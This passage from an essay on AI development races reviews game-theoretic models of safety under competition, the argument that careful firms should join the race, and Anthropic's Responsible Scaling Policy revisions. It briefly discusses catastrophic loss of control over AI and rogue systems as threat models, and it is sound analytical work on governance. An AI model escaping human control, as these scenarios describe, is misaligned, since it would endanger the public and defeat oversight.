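They also ask why drug companies, which gain from being early too, do not all race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In their account, how much care a company takes depends on laws and customers as well as competition.

### Promises, penalties and people who fall behind

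A group led by The Anh Han studied similar races with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that do well instead of calculating the best one. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), two developers advance in rounds towards a large prize. Safe development costs money and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe development costs nothing extra and proceeds at a higher speed s, but the developer risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. The probability of disaster is r for a developer that ignores safety throughout.

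When the prize is large compared with earnings along the way, there are three cases. If r is below 1 − 1/s, the two developers do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe, because the extra speed makes up for the risk. If r is above 1 − 1/(3s), imitation leads the developers to safe development. Between these limits, both would do better if both were safe, but imitation leads them to ignore safety. For a speed of 1.5, this happens when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%.

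Han and his co-authors tested a strategy in which a developer stays safe for as long as its rival does, and found that it did not improve safety. The developer plays safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. The threat of retaliation often sustains cooperation in ordinary repeated games, but here an unsafe developer can win the main prize against a safe one and end the race. A conditional commitment therefore needs further support when a short lead is worth a great deal.

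In the next version of the model, safe developers could slow down unsafe ones, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, but doing so also slowed their own progress. Strong penalties produced safe behaviour throughout the middle range of risk. But they could also suppress risk-taking in the low-risk range, where it was beneficial in the model. Rewards for safe developers did not have this drawback.

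*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore limits penalties to developers that break a promise. Before the race, two developers can agree to be safe in every round. If either refuses, both may take risks without penalty. If one agrees and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. This produced more safety in the middle range than punishment alone and avoided penalising useful risk-taking. In the main version, developers willing to commit behave unsafely when the other side refuses. In a variant, they stay safe regardless, and the results for safety are similar.

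These results assume that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, which is much more realistic for some harms than for others. Where unsafe development is "collectively" better in this model, it is better for the competing developers as a group. A rogue system or a biological attack would also hurt people who stood to gain nothing from the prize, and a regulator would have to consider them even if the developers were willing to gamble with their own returns.

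*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an online experiment in which each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one opponent and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. Participants could see both companies' previous moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The experimenters set the maximum risk of a private setback at 10%, 60% or 90%, and report that falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, one developer's restraint may make a rival that was behind less likely to develop unsafely, since it no longer has to catch up. But the restrained developer will itself fall behind, and its managers may then find it harder to keep to their decision.

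Participants recruited online risk a small payment and answer to no shareholders, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much a real company would change its behaviour. Language models are not an easy substitute for company executives either. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports on AI development races played by language models, which differed in how they responded to risk, opponents and relative progress. Describing the same game in different but equivalent terms could also change how they later played.

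### One developer's restraint compared with a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one developer achieves by slowing down while its rivals choose their own best responses. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes models more capable. A further 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

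Faster research brings the end of the takeoff nearer but leaves less time to learn how to make each new model safe. A catastrophe, by which Gan means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, can begin at any developer and destroys the future earnings of all of them. If none occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize, and those that finish early have better odds. Each developer maximises

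e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (prize × its chance of winning + its other value)

where H is the industry's cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the takeoff. The first factor is therefore the chance that no catastrophe occurs. The second reduces the value of later earnings, with r as the monthly discount rate and T as the month in which the developer finishes. Its "other value" is what the company is worth without the prize.

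The main calibration has three developers and a prize worth three times the rest of each company's value. Gan takes two figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development: at full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The speed of the race is also an assumption. Gan supposes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then adjusts how much a head start improves the odds of winning until self-interested developers would choose that share. With this setting, a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

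The model's main finding is that each of N developers accepts another month's delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here r is the reduction that would be enough if the developers chose a single pace together, κ measures the advantage of a head start, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three developers, each requires a reduction of about 8.3% for a month's delay, compared with 0.25% if they chose together.

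One reason for the gap is that each developer counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, because the rest falls on its rivals. The larger reason is that a developer that slows down may lose the prize to a rival, while the three together lose nothing because one of them wins it anyway. Under a rule that binds all three and serves their joint interests, they would cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power. The takeoff would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%.

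Gan then restrains one developer and lets its two rivals respond. The first two columns show the percentage of computing power used for capability research.

| Restrained developer | Each rival, in response | Chance of catastrophe, one restrained | Chance of catastrophe, same rule for all | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
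| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

If one developer almost stops capability research while the others race, the risk falls by about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule. Even a moderate common rule lowers the risk more than this drastic step by a single company. The risk is 52% with all three developers at 10%, compared with 57% when only one almost stops.

But one developer's restraint can be more valuable than it looks in comparison with a common rule. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. If the rivals had not responded, Gan's formula would give about 61%, so 14 of the 18 percentage points come from the developer's own restraint and 4 from its rivals slowing down. Even with this help, the developer achieves less than a third of the benefit of a common rule, because probabilities do not fall in proportion to hazard. When a catastrophe is very likely, removing a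 third of the hazard still leaves it likely. At Gan's lower starting risk of 25%, the same calculation gives a risk of 18.5% with unresponsive rivals, and this reduction is nearly a third of the benefit of a common rule.

By Gan's formulas, the restraint also cuts the developer's chance of winning the prize from one third to about 1%. The developer's expected payoff falls by roughly a fifth, even though it is more likely to survive. A developer interested only in its own returns would therefore not restrain itself. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge by all developers to keep to the coordinated pace would also fail, because each could gain by speeding up again.

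Whether rivals slow down when one developer does depends on the size of the prize. When one developer drops back, each rival has a better chance of winning. An extra month's lead may then shift the odds more, which encourages speed, but each rival also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages caution. Gan shows that, for small changes from an even race among N developers, rivals slow down if the prize exceeds N(N − 2) times a company's value apart from the prize. This is always true with two developers. With three, the prize must be more than three times that other value. Gan assumes a ratio of exactly three, so rivals don't respond to slight restraint and slow down only when the restraint is large. If the prize were smaller, slight restraint would make them speed up.

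Safety rules can prompt a similar reaction. In Gan's model, when every developer must put 25% of its computing power into safety but can choose its own speed, developers raise their share of capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if they also agreed on a common pace. This is close to Lipsey and Lancaster's point. More safety research is part of the best arrangement, but it helps much less when companies choose their own speed.

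Most of these numbers apply to a scenario, not to the AI industry. The 75% is a judgement from a worked example, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, the model cannot be calibrated, because no value of a head start would make developers choose the assumed speed. The model also assumes that developers cannot change their pace as events unfold, and it ignores their earnings from customers during the takeoff. Gan's common rule serves only the developers' joint interests and leaves out everyone else's losses, so it does not measure how careful developers ought to be.

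### When restraint is in a developer's own interest

Several recent papers disagree about whether fear of a shared catastrophe would make competitors stop racing. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it would not. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the kinds of intellectual work humans can. The first to deploy gets nearly everything, and a catastrophe harms both players equally. Tan finds that under these conditions, the size of the catastrophe does not affect when they deploy.

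A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose catastrophe has probability q whether or not a player races, and the player loses D if it happens. If there is no catastrophe, a player that races has a chance w of winning a prize worth V. Racing is then worth (1 − q)wV − qD and waiting is worth −qD. The difference is (1 − q)wV, which does not depend on D. But if racing raises the probability of catastrophe by an amount d, the difference becomes (1 − q − d)wV − dD. However small d is, a large enough D now makes it better to wait.

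The cancellation therefore depends on assuming that one player's restraint leaves the danger unchanged. That assumption may be nearly right if a reckless rival will deploy the same dangerous system next month. It is wrong in Gan's model, because each developer's research adds hazard. In the example with three developers, it is right only if the rivals speed up by a particular amount. A company that says the catastrophe will come with or without its involvement is making a claim about d and should be able to defend it. Tan's remedies change the payoffs by making developers liable for unsafe deployment or requiring the winner to share the prize.

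Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find more room for restraint. In their model, two firms choose how quickly to advance while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm exceeds that level, both face a risk of disaster that grows with the excess. When the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and the firms' regular earnings are low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which neither firm gains by changing course alone. When they are high, the only equilibrium is "pacing", in which the firms hold back. In between, both are equilibria, so what a firm does depends on what it expects of the other. This case is the most interesting for safety obligations because a credible commitment by one firm might change those expectations.

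Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. This seems to contradict the result of Armstrong and his co-authors that more information increases the danger. The results probably differ because the teams can do different things with the information. In the earlier model, a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by taking more risk to beat it. In an ongoing relationship, firms can also use information to check that others are still holding back, and react if they are not.

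Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If each state thinks losing control would be bad enough, both pause. If they fear it less and are evenly matched, both race. In between, they may face the assurance problem. Under some conditions, the leading state pauses alone because it is likely to win anyway and fears disaster, while the state behind races in the hope of overtaking it. So a state or company with a comfortable lead may have a selfish reason for restraint even when its rival does not reciprocate, though this reason is weaker when the rival is close behind.

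*Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and concludes that racing is in nobody's interest. It argues that racing increases the risk of catastrophe more than supporters of racing think, that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and that cooperation and careful deterrence are safer. If this is right, some actors are racing because they have misjudged their own interests, and better information could change their behaviour. But even if cooperation is better than racing, restraint without cooperation may not be. Tan makes a similar point about a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players can sustain cooperation if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. That model describes a choice made before the race begins, but Tan assumes the rival is already speeding up.

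### From predicted behaviour to a duty

An equilibrium predicts what developers will do, given what they want. That helps with Kugelberg and Stemplowska's question about framing requirements for people who may break them, but much less with deciding what a developer that intends to comply should do. If Gan is right that a pledge would not hold, legislators have a reason not to rely on pledges, but this does not permit a company that has made one to break it. Askell and her co-authors analysed companies as though they cared only about profit, but they found this assumption implausible and warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

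A model also cannot settle how much it matters who causes a harm. Suppose one of the three developers withdraws and its rivals speed up until the total risk is again 5.9%. Two people can accept the same figures and still disagree about the withdrawal. Someone who judges actions only by their results will say it achieved nothing and may have wasted a useful company. Someone who thinks each developer has its own duty not to endanger people will reply that the developer that withdrew has stopped imposing a 2% yearly risk on them, and that its rivals are responsible for the extra risk they chose to take.

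The figures matter more for duties to help, since a company choosing whether to work on reducing its own risk or on getting a common rule adopted should want to know which achieves more. In the example, a developer that says restraint would be pointless would have to show that each rival would respond to its care by raising the rival's own risk from 2% to about 2.7%. In Gan's main calibration, the rivals respond to a large restraint by slowing down. None of these models measures how an actual competitor would react, so a company that relies on this excuse needs its own evidence about its rivals.

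## Joining the race because a less careful developer would otherwise lead it

If one developer's restraint achieves little while its rivals race, a careful company might conclude that it does more good by racing too. Some leading AI companies began because their founders expected somebody to build very powerful AI regardless and wanted somebody careful to be in front. This is the replacement argument, and it belongs to non-ideal theory because its proponents can accept that every developer ought to take more care, and then ask what a careful group should do when some developers won't.

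### What the founders said

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and answered "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation that draws on Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI launched, Musk wrote that Google's AI company DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won.

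Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, gives a similar reason for building frontier models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI models to think and behave, says that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls Anthropic's decision to build it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave that position to others. Anthropic also accepts that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI quite differently, which is close to admitting that its conduct would be hard to justify under strict compliance.

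The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whatever we do.
2. We would build it more safely than the developers who would otherwise lead.
3. A place at the frontier brings influence over research, industry habits and laws that outsiders lack.
4. If our taking part makes the outcome safer, we may take part, even though it would be better if nobody were racing.

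### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a version of this argument in its 2018 Charter. The company said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. It also feared that the last stage before AGI would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

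The promise follows naturally from the replacement argument. A company that races only to keep a careless developer from leading has no reason to race once a careful project is in front. If it keeps racing, it must have had other reasons.

However, the clause covers very little as a conditional commitment. OpenAI promised nothing about a careless rival in the lead, which is the situation its founders feared. It also kept for itself the decision about whether a rival was careful. Musk, at least, deeply distrusted the strongest laboratory of the time, and founders who feel that way may never decide that their main competitor deserves help. The clause also works best if one project is clearly ahead. When three companies are a few months apart, it is hard to tell which should stop and assist which.

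OpenAI cited the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, calls the clause mostly unrealistic in *Principles for the AGI Race*. In April 2026 the company published a new statement of principles, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, noticed that it no longer mentioned stepping aside. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects only that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI would then pause and continue, whereas under the Charter it would have given up its place in the race. OpenAI's website still showed the Charter, including the clause, in June 2026, so it is unclear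 whether the company considers itself bound by the clause.

### Glover's excuse and Williams's chemist

The claim that a company may join the race if joining makes things safer is a moral one, and philosophers were discussing this kind of claim long before AI companies existed. Jonathan Glover's paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses excuses such as that of a scientist who develops chemical weapons because somebody equally able would otherwise take the job. Glover was sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences, so he took the excuse seriously. He contrasted it with the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn's statement that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover worried that someone who follows this rule however much others suffer may care more about having clean hands than about the people who get hurt.

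Glover was much harder on a related excuse, that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. Each bandit takes one bowl. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone's lunch, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that people must count their share of a harm even when nobody could notice that share. A developer that says its entry adds only slightly to the pressure on everyone else is making the same excuse as the bandits.

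Bernard Williams's example of a chemist is even closer to the situation of a careful AI company's founders. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Williams describes George, who has a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will continue without George, and that the job will otherwise go to a man without his scruples, who will probably pursue the work with more zeal.

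Williams accepts these facts but denies that they settle the matter. He objects to the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. He argues that a theory on which George is obviously right to take the job treats him as a channel between other people's projects and the best result, and leaves out the commitments that make his life his own.

This objection is weaker for a company, which has no upbringing or conscience, and outsiders who could be harmed by a catastrophe have little reason to care about its integrity. Its founders and engineers can still raise the objection on their own behalf, and some have resigned for such reasons. Even someone who thinks George should accept the post needs further argument before founding an AI company, because two of the facts that support George's accepting are missing in the company's case.

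The first is that George helps by being slow, because his reluctance holds back weapons research that his rival would have hurried along. But a company that wants to influence the frontier has to stay near it, so it can't be much slower than the developers it distrusts. If George had to match his rival's output to keep his job, his colleague's argument would be much weaker.

George also fills an existing vacancy and so keeps somebody else out, whereas a new company usually joins the developers already there. Even if it is safer than its rivals, it makes things worse unless it takes the place of one of them or changes their conduct. In the earlier example, three developers each have a 2% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, which gives a total risk of 5.9%. If a careful company with a risk of 0.5% replaces one of them, the total falls to 4.4%. If it joins them as a fourth developer, the total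 rises to about 6.4%. To keep the total at 5.9%, it would have to get each of the others to cut its risk to about 1.8%, a small reduction that they might achieve by copying a good safety technique.

### Korsgaard on dealing with wrongdoers

Christine Korsgaard argues for the same permission without adding up consequences. In *The Right to Lie* (1986) she discusses Kant's notorious view that one may not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. Korsgaard finds that Kant's own principles conflict here. One permits an action if it would still achieve its purpose when everybody in the same situation did it. A lie to the murderer passes this test, because a murderer who hides his intentions assumes that nobody suspects him, and so he would believe the lie even if everyone told it. Kant's stricter principle, that we must never treat people merely as means,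 rules the lie out because nobody can agree to being deceived.

She resolves the conflict with a two-level theory modelled on Rawls's distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory. The stricter principle describes how people should live together, and in ordinary life we should act on it. But when following it would make us tools of someone else's evil, we may treat it as a goal to work towards instead of a rule to obey now. Even then, we must still follow the weaker principle as a minimum.

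A developer could use this theory to defend some departures from good scientific practice. In a better world researchers might share their methods freely, but a developer may reasonably keep a dangerous technique from a rival that would misuse it. Racing is much harder to defend on these grounds, because the lie deceives the murderer, whereas the risk from a new frontier model falls mainly on people who have done nothing wrong. Careless competitors also aren't murderers, and several may sincerely think they are the careful ones.

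The replacement argument also does badly on Korsgaard's minimum. If every developer follows the rule "race if you believe you would be a more careful leader than the others", they can all end up racing, because each can believe this of itself. At most one can lead, so the rule fails for the rest, and all of them face the more hurried competition that they gave as their reason for joining. A better rule would be to race only until a careful project is ahead and then help it, which is roughly what OpenAI promised in 2018.

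### Whether the others are certain to race

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine the claim that somebody will build the technology anyway. They start with the usual picture of the race and then revise its payoffs. The numbers are one side's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
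| Usual picture: we hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Usual picture: we race | 4 | 2 |
| Revised picture: we hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Revised picture: we race | 3 | 1 |

In the usual picture, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the safety and rewards of racing, so they lower two of the payoffs. Racing then gains nothing against a rival that holds back, but it is still the better reply to a rival that races, so the decision depends on what the rival will do. They decline to say whether one should race against an opponent who is certain to race, and they think nobody faces such an opponent.

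They also argue that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. Someone who races gives others reason to fear being left behind, and may convince them that mutual restraint is impossible. A side that has not committed to racing can still offer agreements or threaten penalties. If each side assumes that the other is bound to race, its response may cause the other to do so.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's evidence is about states. In 2025 they thought the United States and China were not yet in a race to AGI, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were free to download. More than a year later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still found that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The leading American developers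 plainly are competing with each other, but they often appeal to a race with China when it suits them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued against some rules, such as those on training with copyrighted material, by saying that they would hurt America's chances against China. A company that justifies its pace in this way is relying on a claim about China, and evidence about its American competitors doesn't support that claim.

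*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) separates what people are doing from what it is in their interest to do. Many companies may be hurrying to build AI although hurrying is a poor strategy even for a selfish player, much as chess champions might play each other furiously in a hall where all the prizes are for checkers. The title refers to cities that drag wooden horses through their gates as fast as possible, so that their enemies won't get the treasure first, without checking whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Grace's earlier essay for Time compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them knows that sprinting could drown everybody, but thinks he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint for the riches.

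Grace's comparison shows that being more careful than Bob is a weak reason to run when the ice breaks under either of them and nobody has tried talking to Bob. The man on the ice may still be right about Bob, and the comparison doesn't show that he should stand still if Bob has already started to run.

OpenAI's early emails suggest how a careful newcomer can speed up the race. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk later urged the staff to work with "a high sense of urgency" and wrote that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Though this may be sound commercial advice, it is a bad rule for a company that exists because a rival is dangerously close, since that reason will then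 always seem to apply. Saunders warns against this, calling it racing your own shadow, and wants any developer that races to keep checking how close the others are.

AI might have advanced just as quickly without OpenAI or Anthropic, since Google had the money and the researchers to continue alone. But when Altman wrote his first email, he had only Google to worry about, and by the time Anthropic's founders made the same argument, it also applied to OpenAI.

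### Safety research at the frontier

Defenders of the argument have a good reply to some of this, which is that a careful company also does safety research on the models it builds. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons why safety researchers need the largest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers have to see how each method changes as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, the evidence will probably have to come from studying them. OpenAI also says that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models.

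Anthropic admits that this creates a conflict, since research meant to make AI safer could speed up the spread of dangerous systems. It tried to manage that conflict in the spring of 2022, when it trained the first version of its model Claude and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. So a developer can study a frontier model without selling it, at least for a time. But Anthropic began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so how long the public benefited from its restraint depended on how fast its rivals advanced.

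Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the value of frontier research depends on somebody's ability to slow down. Tests for dangerous capabilities are of little use if a developer can't stop when a test finds one. Faster development also leaves less time for research, as in Gan's model. If development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models. A company that has to speed up to keep its access to frontier models may therefore lose some of the research benefit it wanted that access for.

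Another danger is that keeping up becomes a safety goal in itself. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, lists a botched training run and a missed technical advance among things that would damage the company's safety work. This fits the company's reasoning and may well be true. But once falling behind counts as a safety failure, almost anything that makes a model more capable can count as safety work, and the argument applies to an ambitious developer as much as to a careful one.

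Another common defence compares withdrawal from the race with unilateral nuclear disarmament. Many people who hate nuclear weapons would not want one country to give up its own while hostile countries kept theirs. The comparison has some force if a reckless developer could use its lead to dominate everyone else, but it is weaker in ordinary conditions. Nuclear weapons are meant to deter others without being used, and a country can keep them without building more powerful ones every few months, whereas a company earns money from the use of its frontier models, and training each new one may be dangerous. People who support keeping a deterrent are also usually expected to seek mutual disarmament, so a company that relies on the comparison would at least be committed to working hard for a limit on all developers.

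Some defenders instead compare the developer to a surgeon, who may perform a dangerous operation on a dying patient because it improves the patient's chances. But the operation is permissible partly because the patient agrees to it, and the public has not agreed to anything comparable. A company comes only somewhat closer to having the public's consent if it tells people plainly what it fears and asks legislators to restrain it along with its rivals. Saunders adds that the benefits should clearly exceed the risks imposed on others. In his view, a ratio of 1.1 to 1 would not justify a dangerous step, because the estimates are too unreliable, but 10 to 1 perhaps could. He also wants people without a stake in the company to check the calculation.

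### Professor Procrastinate and the company's own future

So far the careful company has been assumed to stay careful. Its founders may intend that, but they are predicting how people will behave under great pressure, including some who have not yet joined the company.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter invented a case for this problem in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to do it and has the time, so the best thing he can do is accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, even though he could. That would be worse than declining, because if he declined, the editor would find someone else who would write a decent review.

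Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that he ought to decline, because of what he would do if he accepted. Possibilism implies that he ought to take a step that will predictably lead to the worst result, while actualism seems to let him escape a duty because he is lazy. Jackson and Pargetter soften this implication by saying that he still ought to accept and write. If he declines, he does the right thing only because of a fault for which others can blame him.

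The replacement argument looks best to a possibilist. In the example of the developers, suppose that a careful fourth company persuades each of the other three to cut its yearly risk to 1.5%. The total risk is then 4.9%, which is lower than the 5.9% the public faces if the company stays out. But if after a few years the new company rushes like everyone else and loses its influence on the others, four developers at 2% each produce a total of 7.8%. The best course available to the founders is to join and stay careful. If they would not in fact stay careful, an actualist tells them not to join.

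Real founders don't know which it will be. With these figures, and if they care only about the average risk, they should join only if the chance that the company stays careful and influential is above about two-thirds. Sincere intentions don't establish that the chance is that high. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured into a for-profit business. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traces the change to 2024, when OpenAI deleted nearly the whole text and left no mention of safety. A mission statement is weak evidence of conduct. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems more capable than people, is stronger evidence. The company had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but Dung and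 Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. Anthropic has also loosened some of its own commitments, although both companies paused some work in 2026.

Actualism is dangerous for a company that has already joined the race. Managers could use it to argue that they should make a weaker promise because they would break a strict one. That would repeat the mistake of treating their own reluctance as a fact about the world. The reasoning is more defensible for founders who are still deciding whether to start a company, because they will share control with investors and later managers whom they can't command. Their forecast is therefore largely about what other people will do.

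Founders can also try to make their company more likely to act cautiously later. Douglas Portmore asks what an agent can secure by the intentions it forms now, which lies somewhere between what it could do and what it would do by default. For a company, securing later caution means giving someone else the power to insist on it. Emails published by OpenAI show that in November 2015 Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Eight years later the board removed Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. Saunders describes this as a failure of the company's governance, and he lost trust in both the former board and the leadership. A founder who relies on such a safeguard should ask whether it would survive a conflict with the people it is meant to restrain.

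Saunders proposes that a company write an exit strategy, stating in advance what would make it leave the race and how it would do so. The conditions might include a lead large enough to make hurrying unnecessary, or a change in a rival that makes the rival's victory less alarming. A frontier developer could leave by no longer trying to make its models more capable and working instead on making its existing ones reliable. He does not think it could realistically shut down. He takes the idea of an exit strategy partly from Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who joined the Manhattan Project for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first and left when it became clear that he would not. Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed, although they had joined for the same reason.

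## Anthropic's scaling policy: from unilateral promises to separate duties for the company and the industry

A company that doubts how cautious it will be under pressure can publish its limits in advance. Anthropic did so in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. For more than two years the policy consisted mainly of unilateral commitments, which the company said it would keep whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced these commitments with a list of safeguards it plans to provide regardless of what others do and a list of stricter safeguards it recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to alone.

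### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The original policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

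The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its requirements substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, of October 2024, went further by allowing Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and this seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. In that case, Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. The policy therefore already had one rule for ordinary circumstances and another for partial compliance. Anthropic could also amend the policy, and has often done so.

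| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | If-then commitments and AI Safety Levels |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Less prescriptive tests and safeguards; a new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | More thresholds; no more commitment to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
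| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Separate lists for the company and the industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over external reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer employees see unredacted risk reports |

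Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. On 12 November, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still quoted that version's terms as Anthropic's policy.

### Why the company rewrote it

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite by reviewing what it had hoped the original policy would achieve. It had wanted the policy to force its own staff to build safeguards in time, and to start a "race to the top" in which other companies adopted similar rules. It had also expected that reaching each capability threshold would let it show the world that a danger was real, and that governments would be ready to help coordinate the most demanding safeguards by the time models needed them.

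Some of this happened. Anthropic built better filters to block requests for help with weapons and activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy, and California, New York and the EU began to require developers to publish such frameworks.

But the thresholds did not produce agreement about the risks. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the danger was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. A laboratory trial might have settled the question, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The federal government also moved slowly. And a single company may be unable to provide some of the highest safeguards. The research organisation RAND says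 its top security standard, SL5, which is meant to stop priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

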